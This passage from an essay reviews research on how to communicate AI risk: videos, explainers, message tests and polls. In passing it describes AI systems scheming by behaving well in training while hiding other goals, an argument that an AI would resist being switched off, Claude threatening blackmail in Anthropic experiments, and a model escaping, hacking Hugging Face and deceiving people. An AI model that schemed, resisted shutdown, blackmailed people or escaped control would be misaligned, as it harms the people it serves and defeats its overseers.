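The extra believability of video probably does little for someone publishing experts' warnings. Wittenberg and colleagues asked, for example, whether people believed that Bernie Sanders had "actually said" that public college should be free, not whether he was right. Few people doubt that Hinton has warned about AI. Video would help more with an event that sounds made up, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, if footage existed. Looking real can be a drawback in a dramatised film.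 The drones in *Slaughterbots* were entirely computer-generated, and Scharre complained that the slick production hid leaps of logic. Video's advantage may also have shrunk since 2021, now that people know how easy it is to generate a convincing video.

Video's ability to attract attention is probably a more important advantage, but these experiments mostly don't measure it because participants had to look at what they were given. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, suggests in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that people scrolling through a feed may be more likely to stop for a video than for text. A small difference in persuasion could then add up across a much larger audience.

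Video doesn't guarantee an audience, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Few changes to a script could make a video 200 times as persuasive. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them.

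Some viewers of a sponsored video may skip the part about AI, so the real ratio could be much lower. But even if it were a tenth as high, ControlAI would gain far more from reaching a creator's audience than from doubling the effect of each video on its own channel.

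## Explainers and what audiences learn from them

Explainers are supposed to help people understand the reasons for a warning as well as hear it. Someone who watches a news clip may learn only that Geoffrey Hinton is worried, but a good explainer should leave them able to say why, and perhaps to notice if the reason is a bad one. Researchers have mostly checked whether explainers change people's opinions, and seldom whether people could repeat the explanation afterwards.

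### An eight-year-old with a trillion dollars

Explainers about existential risk tend to include a question the audience might ask, an analogy that makes the answer familiar, steps that connect the analogy to AI, and a reply to an objection. One of the four texts that Wilson tested, which adapts an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is short enough to analyze part by part.

One explainer uses an analogy to show why an AI system more capable than people could be dangerous even if people had trained it to be useful. Readers imagine that they are eight years old, have inherited a trillion-dollar company, and must hire someone to run it without a trusted adult to guide them. Some applicants are "Saints", who want what is good for the child, some are "Sycophants", who want the child's approval, and some are "Schemers", who want the company for themselves. The child can't reliably tell them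 apart and may not discover a mistake until adulthood, when it is too late.

| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| The child | People training a system more capable than they are |
| The hiring process | Training, which selects systems by how well they appear to perform |
| The applicants' hidden motives | Inner workings that developers can't read well |
| A Schemer who interviews well | A system that behaves well in training while pursuing another goal |

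The analogy explains why engineers can't simply pick the AI that cares about people, something the ant analogy in *The AI Doc* leaves unexplained. AIs with very different motives can all behave well during a test.

The story is weaker on how likely the bad outcome is. In the story, some of the applicants are Schemers, and a reader who accepts this has already accepted much of the conclusion. Job applicants also arrive with their motives formed, whereas developers have some influence over an AI system's goals through training. The text doesn't answer any objections either. A reader might wonder why the child can't hire several adults to check one another's work, which is roughly what some AI researchers propose.

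Another of Wilson's texts handles objections better. People had often told Wilson that AI is only a machine with no desires, so it has no reason to turn on anyone. Its reply is that an AI designing a nuclear power plant would have reason to avoid being switched off, because otherwise it couldn't finish. Yet this text had the smallest average effect on concern in the pilot, 1.24 on Wilson's scale compared with 1.88 for a story about gradually losing control of AI. With about 25 readers per text, the differences were not statistically significant.

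After reading about the eight-year-old, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned. This figure and the pilot's overall figure of 79% both depend on people correctly reporting how their opinions had changed, and Graham and Coppock found that people often can't do this. Wilson believes that most scepticism about AI risk comes from not understanding it rather than from disagreement, and may be right, but the pilot didn't ask participants what they had understood.

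### The AI in Context film

*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* turns the steps of its argument into the plot of a story, whereas Wilson's text uses an analogy. The presenter, Aric Floyd, tells the story of *AI 2027* with pieces on a table, as in a board game. The story is about what the next few years might look like if AI companies succeed. At the end, Floyd tells viewers what they can do and points them to links.

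A story keeps people watching, but it gives them less help than an argument does in judging each step. A scenario presents each step as the next event, without a reason to believe it, so viewers have to work out for themselves how likely it was. Matt Reardon criticised the film mainly for not making an argument. Some YouTube commenters found it too speculative, and others objected that language models are only "prediction tools" and can't become superintelligent, which is hard to answer without interrupting the story.

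In a December 2025 retrospective, 80,000 Hours reported that its team had expected the film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views; it got 8.9 million. The team's second long film was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that had started calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
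| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

People watched the first film for a total of 84 million minutes, nearly eight times the estimate for *The AI Doc*'s first two weeks in American cinemas. But the average view lasted less than ten minutes, so many people must have left long before the ending and the advice on what to do.

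The team lists more than a dozen possible reasons for the first film's success, including the cinematic look, the presenter, the emotional ending and a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. It calls its repeated testing of titles and thumbnails crucial. Two films are too few to tell which of these mattered. Other channels' videos provide some evidence that the topic helped. A BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna did about eight times as well as that channel's average. The team saw no obvious jump in views when Hank Green, a very popular educational YouTuber, urged followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice.

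80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the films change anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. At 11 cents per hour watched, the equivalent of one reading hour therefore costs between 33 cents and $33. The charity thinks even $33 compares well with its other programmes. This hundredfold uncertainty is far larger than the difference in cost between the two films.

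### Does it matter if an AI "thinks"?

People who write explainers need words for what AI systems do, and the easiest ones are words normally used for people. Critics worry that such words mislead. Emily Bender, for example, objects that calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" suggests the chatbot perceives things.

Betty Li Hou and colleagues tested this worry in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using Americans with no background in computer science. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

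The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blamed when AI caused harm and whether they expected it to replace doctors. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Writers of explainers can therefore probably say that a model "decides" something without immediately distorting readers' views, though years of hearing such language might still have an effect.

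The other 97 people read a packet about severe risks. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse and safety testing as less effective. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising because much of the packet was about that risk.

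Average agreement fell in every group after reading, probably because the second set of statements was stronger. Before reading, participants said whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards they saw stronger ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. On a five-point scale, average agreement fell by 0.14 points after the risk packet, by 0.29 and 0.41 after the two language model packets, and by about 0.7 after the recommendation system packets.

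Hou and colleagues compared the risk readers only with their own earlier answers. The risk readers ended up roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points more worried about losing control than the other groups, so the packet may well have had the effect that the original test missed. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, which makes that result less secure. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, and there was very strong evidence that answers to it changed.

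### Which arguments move people

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) wrote out the main arguments as short numbered steps, with counterarguments underneath. They then ran what they call a casual survey to see how the American public reacted, with results reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Before and after reading one argument, participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered.

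In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. If the arguments had no effect, a gap at least this large between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would still appear roughly 7% of the time.

| Effect on the estimate | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Largest rises | AI gives some people the power to impose futures that others would hate; AI helps create catastrophic tools; events move too fast for people to control |
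| Smaller rises | AI becomes a rival species; capable AI agents pursue the wrong goals; humans are simply outmatched |
| Weakest | AI systems are "black boxes"; AI will have large impacts; many AI systems interact in harmful ways |
| Worst of all | Experts are worried |

The most effective arguments were mostly about people and institutions going wrong, which fits Quinnipiac's finding that Americans worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. The argument about power in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has hardly any technical content. Its claim is that people who agree on what is good today might disagree disastrously if some of them became far more powerful, and that AI could make them so. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

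The expert argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". It may have failed because, as one reader pointed out, anyone who had started with a higher figure had a reason to lower it. This is weak evidence from a handful of people, but it is what one would expect if the public tends to give higher estimates than AI researchers do.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that they may have found it compelling as an argument about music. That would explain the rating, but two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates.

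Objections had a larger effect. In an early round of 40 people, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument without answering them, and 21 participants lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. They didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, but the reversal is too large to dismiss easily. A reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, as the writer of a good explainer would. Grace and Young don't report having tried this, so their survey can't show whether answering an objection undoes the effect of raising it.

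### A test with a placebo essay

The oldest and best-designed of these tests dates from 2016, when the blogger Scott Alexander assigned about 3,000 readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were long explainers about AI risk, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The four explainers did significantly better than the placebo and did not differ significantly from one another.

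About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. That is more than the 44% Coppock found after about ten days in experiments on other subjects, but these participants had volunteered to read long essays for a blogger they liked, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. A commenter wondered whether some had raised their answers out of politeness. Alexander had skipped the first survey for half the participants, so they had no earlier answer to raise. Their results were similar to the others', though politeness could still have affected both groups.

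Alexander also asked participants to rate how likely each step of the argument was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Hardly anyone else has asked about individual steps.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
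| A hostile superintelligence defeats humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

This is more useful to a writer than a single concern score because it shows which claims readers doubt most. They doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century more than they doubted that a hostile superintelligence would win. Their doubt about human-level AI has presumably weakened a good deal since 2016.

The essays emphasised different steps, so each should have had the most effect on the steps it covered best. Alexander found little sign of this. He suggests that people who became more convinced overall may have raised their answers at every step. If so, readers were adjusting their reasons to fit the conclusion rather than learning the argument. The data were too noisy for him to be sure.

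### What readers understood

Believing a step in an argument is also different from understanding it. Grace and Young asked participants whether they understood the argument, but people can mistakenly think they do.

Hou and colleagues tested every participant's comprehension with three multiple-choice questions after each of three articles. They used the test only to exclude people who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right, but the exclusions provide a crude measure of learning. They removed 3 of the 100 people who read the risk packet, 19 of the 400 who read about recommendation systems and 63 of the 400 who read about language models. So nearly one in six people who read about language models failed an easy test immediately afterward. Each topic had a different test, so the language model articles were not necessarily the hardest to understand.

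Both versions of the language model packet had the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer. Of the 200 readers of each version, 25 failed after reading the human-like wording and 38 after the plainer wording. Hou and colleagues didn't analyse this difference, and it could be due to chance. If it is real, sentences in which models "think" may be a little easier to follow, which would be an advantage of the wording that critics dislike.

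Even this test mostly measured memory. For example, readers of the risk packet were asked what Claude had threatened to do and what Hinton was best known for. They could answer both questions without understanding why an AI system might resort to blackmail. The question about "goal drift", in which a system's objectives gradually move away from their original purpose, came closer to testing understanding. A better test would be to describe a new situation and ask readers what they expect to happen. For instance, someone who understood the story of the eight-year-old should be able to explain why a perfect record in training doesn't prove that a system is safe.

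### Putting a price on attention

Without tests of learning, funders tend to compare explainers by how long people watch them. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety*, Abramovitch and Chen turn their adjusted viewing time into a measure of value for money by dividing it by cost. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for estimating how much good a donation does.) The full formula is

*quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost*

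The last three factors on the top line are matters of judgement. The audience weight is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and rises if viewers are more influential or more likely to work on the problem. Fidelity measures the importance and clarity of a minute of the video relative to an average minute from Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety. Alignment runs from −1, for the opposite of the message the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to 1, for exactly that message.

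Miles's own channel is a convenient example. Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million minutes watched at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave the audience a weight of 12, and fidelity is 1 by definition. If alignment is also 1,

*31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar*

For comparison, they calculate that a dollar spent on YouTube advertisements buys about 8 minutes of viewing before any adjustment, and that a dollar spent paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes.

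The result depends heavily on the weights. Michaël Trazzi posts short clips on TikTok, many of them from other people's interviews. With the corrected viewing figures that Trazzi supplied, the comparison looks like this:

| | Robert Miles | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dollar, unadjusted | 32 | 160 |
| Using Abramovitch and Chen's weights (12 and 0.1) | 380 | 16 |
| Using Trazzi's weight for the clips (1.0) | 380 | 160 |

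The adjustment takes Trazzi's clips from five times as cost-effective as Miles's videos to less than a twentieth as cost-effective. Trazzi first proposed a weight of 2.0, then halved it after another commenter questioned the fidelity score. A reader who counted views instead of minutes also got a different ranking, with Trazzi's clips first of ten, AI in Context second and Miles seventh.

Abramovitch and Chen are open about this and published their spreadsheet so that people could enter their own weights. But the weight of 12 for Miles has a rather narrow basis. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Abramovitch met around 46 of them at Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, or at a local social event. They are good judges of who inspired people like themselves, but they may not represent other viewers.

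The supposedly objective numbers were also unreliable. Miles replied that the channel's actual watch time was 46 million minutes, that appearances on the computer science channel Computerphile added about 97 million, and that grants came to only about $300,000. Those figures would make Miles about 15 times as cost-effective, but they leave out Computerphile's own costs and years of unpaid work. Abramovitch counts unpaid time as a cost because the person could have spent it on something else. Even for AI in Context, which supplied its own data, the *AI 2027* film cost $126,000 in this analysis and about $160,000 in the later retrospective, mainly because the two used different values for staff time.

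Several commenters objected to the unit itself. Lucia argued that it measures consumption rather than any change in the world. Another compared using it to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video.

Percy recommends stopping the film to ask viewers questions, and cites a resuscitation course that did this. Six months later, its learners did 29% better than people trained face to face. That result measures learning, though of a practical skill, and it comes from the course's own maker. Percy's equivalent for AI is a question about how important the AI revolution is, put to people before and after a workshop. The share who compare the revolution to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%. This evidence is less convincing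 because it again measures opinion, and participants can easily guess which answer the workshop favours.

Abramovitch replied that minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement, and that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments. He defended the proxy by arguing that people rarely act on a one-minute video but might act on a long podcast or a book. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a minute of one half-hour film is worth as much as a minute of another, and funders may not wait for better evidence. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already cites 120 minutes per dollar to support paying twenty people to make such content for three months.

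Some actions viewers take are easy to count. The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video almost entirely about emailing politicians. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. According to Trazzi, a collaboration between ControlAI and a much larger channel produced far fewer emails, perhaps because the request was not the point of the video. But a creator has to decide which action to ask for before counting it, and 80,000 Hours wrote in its retrospective that it wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what.

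## Extinction, immediate harms or benefits, and fear or hope

The maker of a video about AI has to decide what to warn viewers about before deciding what to ask them to do. Someone who worries mainly about extinction could say so, or could instead talk about jobs and teenagers' use of chatbots because more people seem to care about those. Either message can be frightening or hopeful. Campaigners disagree about both choices, and several randomised experiments provide evidence on them.

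### Does talk of extinction distract from immediate harms?

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this distraction suits technology companies. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023, and *Nature* published an editorial along similar lines.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, all but 1,500 of them American. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would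 differ only in content.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about this much if a quarter of readers moved up one step and the rest didn't change their rating. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which is about half as large relative to the length of the scale and was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

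The table shows what the same headlines did to people's ratings of immediate harms. If they were a distraction, the ratings should have fallen.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The one fall was borderline after the correction and did not recur in the larger repeat. The two increases also shrank. With 69 predictions registered across the three experiments, we should expect a few chance results in either direction. The headlines probably had little effect on how people saw immediate harms, and if anything made those harms look slightly worse.

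Participants also thought AI much less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. It is hard to see how human extinction could have the same impact as misinformation, so perhaps the statements described something milder, or people give a high number to anything that sounds bad. Hoes and Gilardi plot the answers of people who read about benefits, but their article doesn't report estimates of those headlines' effects.

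The experiments deal with individual opinion, which is only part of the complaint. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, but a parliament has limited time, and a foundation that pays for research on one danger has less money for the other. Experiments with five headlines can't show whether warnings about extinction have diverted lawmaking or funding, which would require evidence from legislation and budgets. The article also doesn't report whether reading about immediate harms makes people less worried about extinction, which matters to campaigners who hope to lead an audience from the first subject to the second.

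### Why extinction comes last

Message tests suggest that talk of extinction mostly doesn't hold people's attention, although the distraction argument depends on it doing so. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test of 18 messages, the three about jobs did best on average, followed by the three about children and then those about weapons of mass destruction. Respondents picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling more often than as the most compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second-worst with most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six themes.

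Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. The first is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people cling to their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever reminded them. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then lose it.

The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 1,000 after ten years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat would guess 11. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI systems speeding up AI research, so it feels unrealistic to someone who thinks this way.

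The third is the self-reference effect, which they also used to explain the success of *The Day After*. The effect is that people engage better with information they can connect to their own lives, and a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring all this from other subjects and that nobody has tested it directly on AI. Their own results fit poorly with the first reason, that people avoid thinking about death, because participants were evidently willing to do so when they could picture the victims. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves death, yet it did fairly well, and the children theme led focus groups to bring up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots.

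The self-reference effect has some experimental support, though on topics other than AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about how a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites would affect their own lives. This made both problems feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 on satellites and only 0.16 on science funding, so making a danger feel close doesn't guarantee that people will want something done about it.

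A simpler explanation for extinction's low ranking is that many people accept the risk and still put other things first. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), a poll of 3,008 registered US voters found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Only about 2% did both, which is roughly a third of those who prioritise AI. Voters who prioritise AI are therefore hardly more likely than other voters to expect extinction, although this comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded and the group is small.

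*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which combines five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, found something similar about extinction from any cause. Participants considered preventing it a priority that deserved far more resources. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be higher to justify greater urgency. Someone can therefore think a 5% risk deserves more money and still vote on the price of food, without fearing death or being bad at arithmetic.

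### Preferences and actions

The message test has only three sentences per theme, so one bad sentence can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, its average was zero, which is neutral. Extinction might also have scored higher with better sentences, though probably not high enough to overtake jobs.

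The result suited the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four researchers work. But the researchers write as people who were moved to act by warnings about extinction, so they would presumably have been pleased to find that the same warnings worked on everyone else.

The larger problem is that people may be bad at predicting what would make them act. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to show different advertisements to over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. (This Hinton is not the AI pioneer.) According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said beforehand that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions with pictures of floods did better in the trial. The trial was about climate rather than AI, and clicking on an advertisement is a small step,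 but Trippenbach and colleagues relied on the same kind of stated preference that turned out to be wrong here. Another reason for caution is that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely connected the threat to politics.

In a British trial in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about one of eleven possible harms, then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the scores on an index of that willingness: environmental harm 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

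The leading harm scores exactly 100, so the index is probably relative to the best performer. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the index may make modest differences look enormous. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post doesn't break the signatures down by harm. About 300 people read about each harm, so only large differences would be clear.

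Still, extinction came last again in the British test, which was better designed than the American one. Jobs did much worse than in the American test. People in Britain reportedly mentioned job losses first when asked about AI, so the subject they raise first may not be the one that gets them to act.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, whereas a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes a minute and a protest takes most of a day. The petition also had a local target, which helps a campaign regardless of which harm it talks about.

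In the British trial, reading about AI in warfare reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, which complicates the case against mentioning catastrophe. This fits Grace and Young's finding that an argument about catastrophic tools moved people more than one about the opacity of AI systems. Readers may need an explanation of how the disaster would happen, which the statement "AI could cause human extinction" does not give.

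### Campaigning on one danger to prevent another

If concerns about children and data centres do mobilise more people, a campaigner who mainly fears extinction still needs a reason to think the resulting laws would reduce that risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could also guard against more dangerous systems. They compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they concede that a campaign could end with age limits and parental controls, which would calm the public without making advanced AI any safer.

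*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, public anger about one platform contributed to a broad law with a regulator, and ministers have since extended it to AI chatbots. The example shows that a specific tragedy can lead to general regulatory powers. But it was chosen because it worked, and the post also mentions gun control in the United States, where enormous pressure after school shootings did not work.

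How much a rule against an immediate harm also helps prevent loss of control depends on the harm. Requiring companies to test chatbots on vulnerable users creates inspectors who know how to test AI, which regulating a data centre's water supply does not. Environmental harm, which scored highest in the British trial, may therefore be one of the least useful subjects for someone worried about loss of control, although blocking enough data centres would slow AI development.

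In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. This is some evidence that a campaign for these measures may not need to persuade people first that superintelligence could cause extinction. A campaign to stop development altogether would almost certainly have to, because unemployment and bad chatbots don't seem to justify so drastic a step.

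Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in AI companies, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organisations that survey the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He seems to have the British trial in mind. Ng thinks people already overestimate the environmental impact of data centres, so campaigns on that subject would exploit a mistake.

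Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. Someone who believes that AI endangers both children and humanity can reasonably start with the danger that a parent will listen to. Testing becomes dishonest when the campaigner doubts the claim or hides the campaign's purpose. Ng's side also tests its messages, as the consultancies that advise technology companies make clear.

Concrete messages can also be inaccurate. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, reports in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The report includes a sample script in which AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, but it gives no source for the projection. Viewers might well find this script more believable than a warning about extinction because job loss is more familiar,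 but that familiarity isn't evidence for the 75% figure.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Campaigners don't have to choose one danger and stop there. Engagious recommends starting with what people already believe and moving outwards:

1. current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy;
2. emerging problems, illustrated by the escaped OpenAI model, which hacked Hugging Face and others and behaved deceptively;
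3. future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI threatens humans by itself;
4. specific government measures.

Conservatives, liberals, men and women all responded well to this sequence. The researchers had planned from the start to move from current worries to catastrophic ones, but they hadn't expected to need a real incident in between. The incident made the third step plausible, and many participants were horrified.

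Some reactions differed by group. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Liberals liked the rules but doubted that governments would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. That is encouraging for treaty supporters, but it reflects the views of only a few people in focus groups.

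The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. In response, participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films turn a serious subject into a blockbuster plot, whereas Engagious thinks they gave people a familiar reference point. Both could be right, since a film may make a danger look silly until something similar happens, and then help people understand the news.

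People in the focus groups found loss of control more plausible soon after someone explained one of the 2026 incidents to them, but this doesn't show that the incidents made the public more willing to believe in it. Repeating Jain's poll would be a good test, since it took place in late May and early June, before the full story came out. Quinnipiac found widespread concern about human survival in September, but asked a different question. Other issues still topped voters' concerns in late October, so any change in belief had not yet changed what they vote on.

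Even the earlier trend is uncertain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of them from the same foundation, describe this concern as steady at around 60%. Differences in the polls' wording would explain the contradiction, but would also make the fall meaningless.

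The two big message tests may be out of date, because both took place before the Hugging Face incident, when there was no such example to cite in a message about AI escaping human control.

Communicators without a suitable incident can make a danger concrete by telling a story about an invented person. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one AI risk, such as biased face recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics about the scale of the problem. Both versions increased concern, but the one about a victim increased it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid.

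The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was hypothetical, while the other stories came from news reports. So a future catastrophe, when told through an individual victim, was more compelling than several harms that had already happened. This counts against the idea that only present harms can move people, and suggests that extinction does badly in surveys partly because its victims are everyone rather than a particular person.

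Ward and colleagues contrast two ways of describing dangerous AI. In one, somebody asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level. In the other, AI systems earn money and rent more hardware until there are billions of these systems. The second is easier to picture. A commenter pointed out that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to alarm anyone, and that rising concern is a good sign only if people have also understood something true.

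### Messages about benefits

The industry's own messages also win limited agreement. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans and asked whether they agreed with quotations about AI, without naming the speakers. Among the favourable quotations, Sam Altman's statement that AI will speed up scientific progress and improve lives did best, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. The least popular favourable quotation was the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation", with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. A call from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, to cut red tape so that American companies can win ranked between the two.

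By comparison, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, which seems hard to object to. A fairer match for Andreessen is Senator Josh Hawley, who says that AI works against working people and is installing "a rich and powerful elite"; 44% agreed. Toscano and Stone, who chose the quotations, work with the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against limits on states' power to regulate AI. But the preference for science over grand claims fits CBS News' finding that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

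Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe much of it. They doubted that AI would bring miraculous gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy, or that it would solve the energy problem it was creating. They also didn't want an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children. The research was meant to find a persuasive case for safety rules, so a company that believed the optimistic arguments might have written a better script.

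*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, tested several pro-AI arguments in Britain. Only one measurably shifted public opinion, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%, a large effect for a single argument. Fewer than 2% of the technology professionals Teneo polled could identify more than half of the arguments that the public or politicians found most compelling. Teneo sells communication advice, so it benefits from telling companies that they communicate badly, but the failure of optimistic scripts in America suggests that it is at least partly right.

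Part of the difficulty is that many people no longer believe reassurances about AI. Blue Rose Research found in March 2026 that 56% of Americans distrusted government and technology leaders who said AI would create gains for everyone, and 67% distrusted those who said it would not cause widespread job losses. It takes less trust to believe a promise of a specific medical advance than a promise of prosperity for all.

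### Fear, hope and the belief that something will work

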